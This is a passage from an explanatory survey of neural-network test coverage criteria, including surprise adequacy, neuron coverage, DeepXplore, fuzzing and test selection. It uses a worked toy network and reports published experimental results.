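Suppose the example network's training data are the four inputs of its first table. The unflagged ones have traces (0, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.3), and the flagged one has (0.4, 0.3). Here are the scores of four new inputs, none of which the network flags:

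| Test input | Trace | Nearest unflagged training trace | dist_a | dist_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| (0.8, 0.75) | (0.3, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| (0.4, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 1.41 |

If the network's owners wanted a threshold of 1.5, the third input is the one it gets wrong. The fourth is much more surprising, but the network gets it right. Surprise measures how unfamiliar an input is. Unfamiliar inputs may be more error-prone on average, but a tester still needs an oracle to find the errors.

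The distance version requires classes, so it doesn't suit a network that outputs a steering angle. The likelihood-based version doesn't have this restriction. It places a small bell-shaped bump K on each of the N training traces and averages their heights at the new trace, a technique called kernel density estimation:

f(x) = (1/N) × sum over training inputs x_i of K(trace(x) − trace(x_i))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

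The density f(x) is low where training traces are rare, so the surprise is high there. With bumps of width 0.1 on the three unflagged traces, the density is about 2.98 at the input (0.8, 0.75) and 0.097 at (0.4, 1), which gives surprise scores of −1.09 and 2.33. The tester has to choose the width, or bandwidth. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also drop neurons that hardly vary and use one layer at a time, because the calculation over all neurons failed for lack of numerical precision.

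Surprise adequacy scores one input. To score a suite, the tester picks an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and computes surprise coverage:

SC(T) = (number of buckets that contain the surprise of at least one x in T) / n

With U = 2 and n = 4, the inputs in the table reach the first three buckets, which gives 75%. The score falls to 50% if U is 4. It also falls to 50% if U is 1, because the most surprising input then lies outside every bucket. The printed formula starts the first bucket just above 0, so the input with a surprise of exactly 0 never counts, and neither do negative likelihood scores.

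The buckets make this a coverage criterion in the usual sense because they provide a fixed list of units to cover. The upper bound U is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being useful, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animals. The method does not determine U, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose it by hand. Their bounds for the likelihood version range from 5 for a steering network to 2,000 for a digit recogniser. They used 1,000 buckets, and since each input falls into at most one, full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests.

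### Evidence on surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that classifiers were less accurate on more surprising images, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also tried to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. They measured detection by AUC, roughly the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image, so guessing gives 50%. Using distance-based surprise over all neurons, they achieved 97% to 99% on MNIST, depending on the attack.

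Measuring surprise in the wrong layer can make it fail to detect adversarial images. For one attack on the MNIST network, likelihood-based surprise scored 99.6% in one layer but 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the originals. A tester who doesn't know the attack in advance has no reliable way to pick the right layer.

Surprise coverage responded more to unusual inputs than neuron coverage did. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set, likelihood-based surprise coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. They also retrained networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations, which is suggestive but not decisive. The largest improvement they claim, 77.5%,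 is relative. Accuracy against one attack was 15.6% after training on the narrowest range and 27.7% after the widest.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, partly reproduced the detection results on 100 MNIST networks that differed only in the randomness of training. The distance version had a mean AUC of 97% on adversarial images and 84% on realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast. The likelihood version had 92% and 78%, and its AUC on adversarial images varied between 88% and 96% across networks. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging it over several independently trained networks. This suits research on the metric but is of limited help to someone testing one particular network.

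The distance version is also slow, because it compares every test with every training trace. Weiss and colleagues cut the time for the MNIST test set from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop, and using only a third of the training data reduced the detection of adversarial images by less than 1%. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues needed over 12 hours to score one test suite, compared with several minutes for criteria that are quick to update.

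### Causal coverage

Distances and densities describe where traces lie, but not which neurons influence which others. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) proposed causal coverage in *CC* to address this. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, it uses statistical independence tests to capture causal relationships between neurons. The motive for such a criterion, given in the thesis *Causality-driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems*, is that conventional testing often relies on correlations, which spurious relationships in the data can make misleading.

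An independence test checks whether knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Suppose neuron a feeds neuron b, and b alone feeds neuron c. The activations of a and c are related, but once b's activation is known, a's doesn't help to predict c's, so a test that takes b into account will find no direct link from a to c. The wiring of a network also helps to distinguish causes from correlations. If x1 and x2 tend to be high together, then h1 and h2 will be correlated, but neither can affect the other because they are in the same layer.

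A tester can detect more relations with a more varied test suite. If x2 never exceeds 0.5, the example network raises no flag whatever h1 is, so the flag looks independent of h1. If x2 = 1, the network raises a flag exactly when h1 exceeds 0.1, so the dependence is visible. A statistical test for dependence still needs a cut-off for how much evidence is enough, and it needs enough inputs to distinguish a relation from chance.

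### Neural coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on causal coverage, wanted a criterion with no cut-offs at all. They argue that a coverage criterion for neural networks should

1. describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely,
2. characterise the correlations between neurons,
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer's neurons are distributed,
4. take account of the density of that distribution, so that both common and rare behaviour matter,
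5. be able to use knowledge from the training data,
6. run as matrix operations, which modern hardware does quickly,
7. update cheaply when a new test arrives, and
8. have no hyperparameters, meaning settings such as thresholds that the tester must choose.

They then propose neural coverage (NLC), which they assess as the only one of 13 criteria to meet all eight requirements. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they wrote the requirements and designed NLC to meet them.

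NLC starts from the covariance matrix of a layer. For neurons i and j, the entry is

cov(i, j) = mean of (h_i − mean of h_i) × (h_j − mean of h_j)

where the means are over the test suite. The entries on the diagonal, with i = j, are the variances of single neurons. The others are positive if two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. The score of a layer with m neurons is the average absolute value of all entries, and the score of the network is the sum over its layers:

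NLC_layer = (1/m²) × sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|

NLC = sum over all layers of NLC_layer

On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the example network's hidden layer has the traces (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both neurons have a mean of 0.25 and always differ from it by 0.25, so both variances are 0.0625. The neurons move in opposite directions, so their covariance is −0.0625. The matrix is

| | h1 | h2 |
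|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| h2 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |

and the layer score is (4 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.0625.

To evaluate NLC, Yuan and colleagues compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of those images, and with 100,000 such copies. They assume the original images are the most diverse set and should score highest. On ResNet50, NLC rose by 1.03 for the original images, 0.05 for the smaller set of copies and 0.47 for the larger one. Multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 8.5, 27.0 and 28.4 percentage points for the same three sets, in that order, so the original images scored lowest. Yuan and colleagues conclude that scores on most earlier criteria depend more on the number of tests than on their diversity.

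### The objection that NLC isn't a coverage criterion

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, including two of the inventors of surprise adequacy, argue that NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage criterion. Because NLC is built from variances, it can fall when tests are added to the suite. In the example network, adding (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers the hidden layer's score from 0.0625 to 0.0417, even though (1, 1) is the only one of the three inputs that raises a flag.

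Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so their method updates the score only when it increases. This rule leaves out (1, 1), and the hidden layer's score stays at 0.0625. But if the tests run in the order (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), the score rises from 0 to 0.0156 and then to 0.0417, and all three tests count. The same suite can therefore score 0.0625 or 0.0417, depending on the order of its tests.

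Kim, Humbatova and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling each test set 20 times. Across three networks, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are too small to reverse the comparison with noisy copies, where the ResNet50 scores differed by more than a factor of two, but they would be a problem for a developer checking whether a few dozen new tests added anything.

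They say they found no other criterion with the same defect. Cluster-based coverage may be an exception. (Yuan and colleagues abbreviate it to CC, like causal coverage, but it's a different method.) It counts clusters of traces, and a trace starts a new cluster if it is farther than some threshold from the existing ones. Suppose the threshold is 1, the first trace in each cluster represents it, and three traces lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line. If 0 comes first, they form two clusters, but if 0.6 comes first, they form only one.

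NLC also has no general maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue in their original paper that coverage of a network isn't simply analogous to coverage of software. They don't try to set a maximum because nobody can yet eliminate mispredictions. Instead, they suggest treating a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have nearly fully explored the network's behaviour.

The example network shows why this can fail. Its hidden activations can only range from 0 to 0.5, so the highest score the hidden layer can reach is 0.0625. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) already reach it, so a tester who watched this layer would stop there and never see a flag.

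### What the sum leaves out

NLC reduces a covariance matrix, which describes how neurons vary together, to one number. Because it uses absolute values, it loses the sign of each correlation. The suite (0, 0), (1, 1) gives the hidden layer a score of 0.0625, the same as the suite (1, 0), (0, 1). NLC was meant to improve on criteria that treat neurons separately, but its hidden-layer score can't distinguish these suites either.

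Adding the output layer separates the two suites. The output score is −0.6 on (0, 0) and 0.4 on (1, 1), which gives a variance of 0.25 and a total NLC of 0.3125. The output score is −0.1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the total stays at 0.0625. But the output layer contributes 80% of the first suite's total. In real networks, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of NLC in every case they examined. Scale is one likely cause, since doubling a layer's activations quadruples its contribution to NLC.

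This is hard to defend on the ground that the deepest layers contain the most abstract features, because Yuan and colleagues intended to include all the layers, and a tester who wants only the last one can measure it directly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest reporting a score for each layer, but one test suite may then score higher than another in some layers and lower in others, with no overall winner.

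They also propose replacing the sum of absolute values with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the traces spread. For two neurons, it is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. Here is how the two scores rank three suites on the hidden layer:

| Test suite | NLC of the hidden layer | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.0625 | 0 |
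| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.0313 | 0.0039 |
| the same four plus (0.75, 0.75) | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

(The NLC column is the plain formula, without the rule about updating only on increases.)

The determinant ranks the four corners above the two-input suite, which seems right, whereas NLC does the opposite. But the determinant can also fall when a test is added, as the last row shows. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that using it would leave NLC's fundamental problems unsolved and take more computation. The determinant is also zero if any neuron never varies, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons would therefore need at least 4,097 tests for a nonzero score.

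### The dispute over the experiments

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also reject the rankings of test suites that Yuan and colleagues used to judge the criteria. One ranking involved 1,000 test images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's predictions. Yuan and colleagues assumed that this suite should score below the 10,000 original images because it was smaller and caused no errors. Of the four criteria they compared on this point, only NLC gave it the lower score in every setting. The critics reply that such changes push images towards the boundaries between classes, where a later version of the network may well fail.

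The critics tested this with 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberately planted faults. A suite "kills" a mutant if it exposes the fault. The original images killed 44 mutants, and the altered images, supposedly the weaker suite, killed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images are clearly worse tests, though a difference of two mutants doesn't establish that they are better. The size of the altered suite is also unclear. The critics define it as 1,000 images in one place, but say the version in this experiment was made from the original test set. If it was ten times larger than the one Yuan and colleagues used, the result is a weaker objection to their ranking.

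The critics' evidence on diversity is less convincing. They made noisy copies of 100 random images and found that the average distribution of activations stayed close to that of the full test set. They conclude that the copies retained most of the diversity. But a random sample of 100 images can match the test set's average distribution and still leave out most of its unusual images.

### NLC as a guide for search

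NLC is best supported as an objective for generating tests. Apart from the problem of falling scores, its critics accept this use and say that part of the original evaluation was properly designed. A search program only has to check whether the next input adds something new, so it doesn't need a percentage or a maximum score.

Yuan and colleagues altered images at random and kept a new image only if it raised coverage and was not too different from its source. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, they kept 10,000 images using NLC, and the network misclassified 8,716 of them. Using neuron coverage, they kept 1,817, with 1,063 errors. Random alteration without either check produced 4,730 errors in 10,000 images. Using multisection coverage, they kept none, probably because small random changes seldom push a neuron into a section that no earlier input has reached. NLC can respond to much smaller changes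 because its score is continuous.

The absence of hyperparameters is also an advantage, given how much thresholds and section counts affect the other criteria. But the critics point out that NLC avoids hyperparameters by dropping cut-offs, which also causes its problems, because without cut-offs there is no fixed list of units to count. They think a continuous criterion might still avoid falling scores if it measured the volume of activation space that the tests cover, since adding a test can't shrink that volume. However, a single trace has no volume, so such a criterion would probably need a radius around each trace, and the tester would have to choose that radius.

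## Generating test inputs that raise coverage

A coverage report can list the neurons the tests missed, but the tester still has to find inputs that activate them. Existing data may not contain any. For example, 22 neurons in LeNet-1 never exceeded the threshold on any MNIST test image. Researchers have therefore built programs that alter existing inputs to raise coverage. They have also used coverage to choose which unlabelled inputs people should label.

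### DeepXplore's search

Pei and colleagues combined neuron coverage with a search for disagreement in a test generator called DeepXplore. It needs at least two networks for the same task and a set of unlabelled seed inputs. For each seed, it does the following:

1. Run the seed through all the networks and note the class c on which they agree.
2. Pick one network, j, at random. The search will try to change this network's answer.
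3. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises the objective below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the networks disagree, then keep the input as a test, record the neurons it activated and move to the next seed.

The program stops when neuron coverage reaches a target that the tester chose. The objective is

objective(x) = (sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k except j) − λ1 × F_j(x)[c] + λ2 × f_n(x)

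where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. Raising the objective keeps the other networks confident in c, makes network j less confident in it, and pushes up the activation of the unused neuron. The numbers λ1 and λ2 set the relative weight of these aims.

DeepXplore raises the objective by gradient ascent. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, multiplies it by a step size s and adds the result to the input. Training a network involves a similar calculation but changes the weights instead of the input.

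Suppose a second network does the same job as the example network but subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.6. It flags inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.5, which is the rule the owners wanted. Neither network flags the seed (0.7, 0.7). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each network's confidence in "no flag" be minus its output score, let j be the second network, set λ1 = 2 and leave out the neuron term. While both hidden neurons are active,

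objective = −(h1 + h2 − 0.6) + 2 × (h1 + h2 − 0.5) = h1 + h2 − 0.4

so the search raises both inputs equally. With steps of 0.04, it goes to (0.74, 0.74) and then to (0.78, 0.78), where x1 + x2 is 1.56. The second network flags this input and the example network doesn't, so the search has found the example network's fault without using a label.

The outcome here depends heavily on the step size and λ1. A step of 0.15 would jump over the faulty strip to (0.85, 0.85), which both networks flag. With λ1 = 1, the two networks' gradients would cancel out and the search would never move.

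Exact cancellation is unlikely with real networks, but it is still hard to find inputs on which similar networks disagree. When the training sets of two LeNet-1 copies differed by one image, Pei and colleagues found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. The search took an average of 616 steps when the sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000.

The neuron term has a weakness too, because it can only help with a ReLU neuron that is already active but below the coverage threshold. At (0.7, 0.3), for example, the sum inside h2 is −0.2, so h2 is zero and stays at zero if x2 rises slightly. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the term gives the search no direction. This may be one reason Pei and colleagues found some neurons in fully connected layers so hard to activate.

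### Realistic changes and the missing oracle

Unrestricted gradient ascent can turn a photograph into noise, so DeepXplore adjusts the gradient at each step to satisfy constraints that the tester supplies. Pei and colleagues used three kinds for images:

- make every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount,
- change only one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens,
- darken several tiny patches, as if there were dirt on the lens.

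For Android apps, the program had to leave the code unchanged and could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it needs.

These constraints also help replace the missing test oracle. If a slightly darker picture still shows the same thing, its correct label hasn't changed. All the networks agreed on the seed, so if one now gives a different answer from the rest, at least one network is wrong.

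The disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. When Pei and colleagues need a label, they take the majority's answer. In the example above, the network that changed its answer is right, but two copies of the example network would outvote it.

DeepXplore also argues that networks are unlikely to share a mistake, because developers mostly build and train them independently. But in the paper's experiments, the three networks for each task learned from the same dataset, and the three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design, which seems to make shared mistakes more likely.

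### What DeepXplore found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks with 2,000 seeds each. For images, they allowed only changes in brightness in these runs.

| Task | Difference-inducing inputs found for each of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Classifying photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Detecting malware in PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
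| Detecting malware in Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

On average, DeepXplore found one such input per second on a laptop. In the best-known example, a driving network correctly output a left turn for a picture of a bend. When DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly, the network output a right turn, which would have sent the car into the guardrail.

The Android results are easier to interpret than the others. In one case, DeepXplore added entries to a malicious app's manifest, including one for Bluetooth, and the detector classified the app as harmless. The app was still malicious because its code was unchanged, so one can call this an error without consulting a second network.

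The counts don't measure how often the networks would fail in use, because the search looks for changes in brightness that cause failures. Pei and colleagues also warn that many difference-inducing inputs can have the same underlying cause.

They tried two uses for the generated inputs, and the first was retraining. They added 100 generated digits, with majority-vote labels, to the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained three networks for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The networks had started at 98.3% to 99.0% accuracy on the ordinary test images, so they could gain at most 1.7 points. A difference of 3% therefore suggests that the alternatives lowered accuracy or that the comparison used other images.

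The other use was to find corrupted training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 network on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. The training images most similar to these included 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. This figure doesn't measure how many correctly labelled images the method wrongly flagged. The method also needs a network trained on clean data, and someone who has clean data may have simpler ways to find the bad labels.

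### How much the coverage term contributed

Most of these results could come from the search for disagreement alone. Pei and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by running DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with the neuron-coverage term switched off (λ2 = 0) and on (λ2 = 1), and repeated the comparison three times.

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Average distance from seed, off → on | Difference-inducing inputs, off → on |
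|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of difference-inducing inputs by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the distance from the seed, which they call diversity, rose by 7% to 30%. In their view, the program found fewer repetitions of the same fault and more varied faults.

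The distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels between a generated image and its own seed, so it doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from one another. Since only brightness could change, a larger distance mainly means a brighter or darker picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel in the first run rose from about 0.30 to 0.36. A digit that is 36% darker doesn't necessarily reveal a different fault from one that is 30% darker.

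The experiment also has no control for adding an arbitrary extra term. A term that pushed the image in a random direction might also delay the disagreement and leave the image further from its seed. With the term off, the distance ranged from 170.8 to 237.9 between runs, a wider gap than the term produced in any run. The effect had the same direction in all three runs, so it is probably real, but three are too few to estimate its size well.

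The experiment shows that the coverage term changes which inputs the search finds and reduces their number, but not that it exposes more distinct faults. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study in which considering neuron coverage also led to fewer test inputs.

One way to count distinct faults is to cluster misclassified inputs by their features and treat each cluster as one fault, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. To check the grouping, they retrained networks on part of a cluster. Accuracy rose by 67% to 87% on the rest of that cluster, depending on the dataset, but only by 16% to 32% on other clusters. Applying the same method to the two sets of DeepXplore inputs would test Pei and colleagues' claim much more directly.

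### Transformed images

*DeepTest* tests a network without needing a second one. It alters road images to imitate conditions such as blur, rain and fog, and uses neuron coverage to guide the choice of alterations. Adding fog to an image doesn't change the road, so the steering angle should stay roughly the same. Testers call this expected relation between outputs a metamorphic relation.

A relation can expose inconsistent answers, but it misses errors that the network makes consistently. If the example network's two warning signs matter equally, swapping x1 and x2 shouldn't change the answer. The network always satisfies this relation, even though its threshold is wrong.

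The relation also has to be true. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) transformed CIFAR-10 images and assumed that each kept its original label. Their network misclassified about 14% of the untransformed images. The error rate was 14.8% on randomly chosen shifted images, 26.7% after a change in brightness and 66.3% after blurring. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is very destructive on such small images. Many of the blurred images may be unrecognisable, in which case misclassifying them isn't a fault.

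### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool also keeps a pool of promising inputs. It takes an input from the pool, alters it, runs the program on it and measures coverage. If coverage rises, the tool adds the new input to the pool. Guo and colleagues say this approach assumes that greater coverage is linked to a higher chance of finding errors. The loop can work with activations alone, without gradients. In their experiments with NLC, Yuan and colleagues also altered inputs at random and used coverage as feedback.

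Two early tools, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, differ in how they determine whether an input adds coverage. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024), TensorFuzz adds noise to inputs and uses a fast nearest-neighbour search to describe coverage, much as in cluster-based coverage. DeepHunter lets the tester choose among several criteria, including those of DeepGauge, and has its own strategy for altering inputs.

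A fuzzer has to change images enough to matter without changing their content. Li, Wong and colleagues use a rule with two cases. If the fuzzer changes less than a share α of the pixels, it may change each of them by any amount. Otherwise, it may change each pixel only by less than a share β of the full range. For a 28-by-28 image with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the fuzzer may change up to 15 pixels by any amount, or any number of pixels by less than 51 grey levels (out of 255). The rule is easy to check, but changing 15 well-placed pixels could make a 3 look close to an 8.

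Li, Wong and colleagues also replace random changes with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful candidates. They aim to raise multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together. These aims conflict because an activation within a neuron's training range can't also lie outside it. They report that their algorithm raised coverage by about 12% on VGG16 and about 40% on LeNet networks. The extra coverage only matters to a tester if it helps to expose faults.

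The same search can have a different internal target. Jin and colleagues argue that some coverage criteria take their activation ranges from well-trained networks, and may therefore miss faults caused by corrupted data or incomplete training. Their tool, DeepSensor, looks for the neurons that contribute most to the change in a network's error when the input changes slightly, then searches for inputs that activate as many of these neurons as possible. In their own evaluation, it found about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as the best earlier methods, and about 5 times as many from polluted training data.

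### Solving for an input

Random changes can miss a coverage unit that few inputs reach, and gradient ascent can stall at an inactive neuron. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", avoids both problems. It runs the program on a concrete input, then treats the input as an unknown and solves for a new one that meets an uncovered requirement. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* presents DeepConcolic, a tool that brings this method to neural networks.

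Constraint solving works well with ReLU networks because, once the on/off pattern of the neurons is fixed, each neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The coverage requirements then become linear inequalities, for which efficient solvers exist.

If the test suite for the example network contains only (1, 0), h2 is uncovered. To switch on h2 and keep h1 on, the solver must find an input with x1 and x2 both greater than 0.5 and at most 1. The solutions nearest to (1, 0) have x1 = 1 and x2 just above 0.5, such as (1, 0.51). Gradient ascent on h2 from (1, 0) would stay at that point.

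A solver can also show that a requirement is infeasible. One example is the earlier requirement to raise a flag while h2 is zero. If h1 is on, the flag requires x1 − 0.5 − 0.6 > 0, so x1 would have to exceed 1.1. If h1 is off, the output score is −0.6. Neither pattern has a solution, so a tester can remove the requirement from the list. A large network has far too many patterns to check them all this way.

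The DeepCT results showed that a solver can reach far more combinations of neurons than random variation can, but the many solver calls take time.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Testers often have more inputs than they can label, and they can use coverage to choose which ones to label. In the "total" version, the tester ranks inputs by how many units each covers by itself. In the "additional" version, the tester repeatedly picks the input that covers the most units not yet covered.

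The main alternative looks only at the network's output and picks the inputs on which the network is least certain. DeepGini, a common method of this kind, as *AdaStop* (2026) explains, uses the Gini impurity of the output probabilities:

Gini(x) = 1 − (sum of the squared class probabilities)

With two classes, this is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1.

A tester has four unlabelled inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.75), and money to label two. With a coverage threshold of 0.4, neuron coverage selects (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the example network classifies correctly. Selection by uncertainty starts with (0.8, 0.75), whose output score of −0.05 is closest to zero, and so finds the fault. With a threshold of 0, coverage would also select (0.8, 0.75) first, because that input activates both neurons.

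Selecting inputs by uncertainty works here because the fault lies next to the network's decision boundary. If the owners also wanted an alarm at (0, 0), perhaps because no signal from either sensor means a power failure, the network's score of −0.6 would be wrong. But selection by uncertainty would rank that input last.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on eight combinations of dataset and network. The candidates were transformed images, and each method selected 5% of them. These are the average shares of selected images that the networks misclassified, calculated from their results:

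| Selection method | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| Random | 25.3% |
| Neuron coverage | 25.3% |
| Neuron path coverage | 26.2% |
| Multisection coverage | 26.7% |
| Distance-based surprise | 28.3% |
| DeepGini | 56.2% |

On average, neuron coverage was no better than picking images at random. Multisection coverage varied more, finding twice as many errors as random selection for LeNet-1 on MNIST but about half as many for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

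One argument for coverage is that it finds more varied errors, as Pei and colleagues claimed for DeepXplore. Huang and colleagues tested this by counting the distinct pairs of correct and predicted labels, such as a 4 read as a 9. With up to 20% of the images selected, neuron coverage found less variety than random selection in all eight cases, while DeepGini found more in six. These results weaken the general argument, but they don't directly refute the claim about generated inputs because they concern selection.

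Coverage selection is also slow. The additional version compares the remaining candidates again after every choice, while DeepGini calculates one number per input and sorts the list once. Huang and colleagues report that selection by multisection coverage generally took several hours.

The most recent comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, used six image and text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. It measured how early each method's ranking places the misclassified inputs. A score near 100% means that the errors come first and are few, and a random order scores about 50%. Here are the scores of total neuron coverage and DeepGini:

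| Dataset | Clean: coverage | Clean: DeepGini | Adversarial: coverage | Adversarial: DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 31.9% | 83.7% | 63.5% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.2% | 77.2% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67.0% | 88.7% | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | 67.9% | 86.9% | 67.1% | 84.3% |
| AGNews (news texts) | 52.3% | 85.1% | 42.7% | 75.8% |
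| DBPedia (encyclopedia texts) | 28.1% | 90.7% | 25.4% | 82.7% |

DeepGini scores by far the highest on all the clean data. Coverage ranks the clean DBPedia texts so poorly that reversing its ranking would raise the score to 71.9%. Additional neuron coverage scored between 49% and 51% in all 18 settings, probably because a few inputs cover nearly every neuron that can be covered, and the order of the rest is then arbitrary.

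The adversarial sets are an exception, because coverage beat DeepGini on three of them and had the best score of any method on SVHN. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes may activate rare internal states. Another likely reason is that such attacks can make a network confidently wrong, which would explain why DeepGini was close to random on the same three sets. A tester who expects attacks therefore has some reason to look at activations as well as outputs.

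Activations may be more useful when compared with those of the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues' own method, DuFP, makes this comparison in the second-to-last layer and ranks an input as suspicious if it lies between two classes or far from its predicted class. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. This result calls for some caution, because Huang and colleagues' method also clearly beat DeepGini in their own experiments, with an average of 74.2%, but ranked well below DeepGini in this newer comparison.

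A tester may also label a small sample of new data to estimate a network's accuracy on it. Selecting that sample by uncertainty works badly because it deliberately picks hard cases. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods and recommend those that favour diverse inputs for this purpose. Their diversity group includes neuron coverage and multisection coverage, but also two methods that measure the variety of the inputs' features directly, so the recommendation isn't specifically evidence for coverage. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, images chosen by neuron coverage had an error rate close to that of a random sample. That is a poor result for finding faults but roughly what an accuracy estimate needs, and random sampling provides it without recording any activations.

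## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

People who test by coverage usually assume one or more of three things: that a suite with higher coverage reveals more faults, that a search guided by coverage produces more failures or more useful ones, and that retraining on the resulting tests improves the network. Each could be true without the others. Most experiments on these assumptions date from 2019 to 2023 and mainly used image networks with at most tens of millions of parameters.

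### What counts as a fault

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a failure (a wrong output) from a fault (its underlying cause). The fault may lie in the training data, the design of the network or the training software. Because a network's failures are hard to trace to separate causes, most studies count failures and call them faults or defects.

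The studies also count different kinds of failure. In an example from Byun and colleagues, a network that confuses a mule with a similar-looking donkey makes an ordinary misprediction, while one that takes a donkey for a cat because somebody has tampered with the picture has been given an adversarial example. Other studies use mutants.

Here is one input of each kind for the example network, whose owners want it to flag any input with x1 + x2 above 1.5:

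| Kind of fault | Revealing input | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misprediction | (0.8, 0.75) | The sum is 1.55, but the network raises no flag |
| Adversarial example | (0.82, 0.77) | An attacker lowers both values of (0.85, 0.8) by 0.03, and the flag disappears |
| Mutant that subtracts 0.7 instead of 0.6 | (0.9, 0.75) | The original network raises a flag and the mutant doesn't |

An input can expose a mutant even when the original network handles that input correctly, so a test suite can expose many mutants without revealing any error in the network itself. In the dispute over NLC, for example, altered images that caused no errors exposed slightly more mutants than the ordinary test images did. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic testing, in which a test fails if the outputs don't have the expected relation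 to each other.

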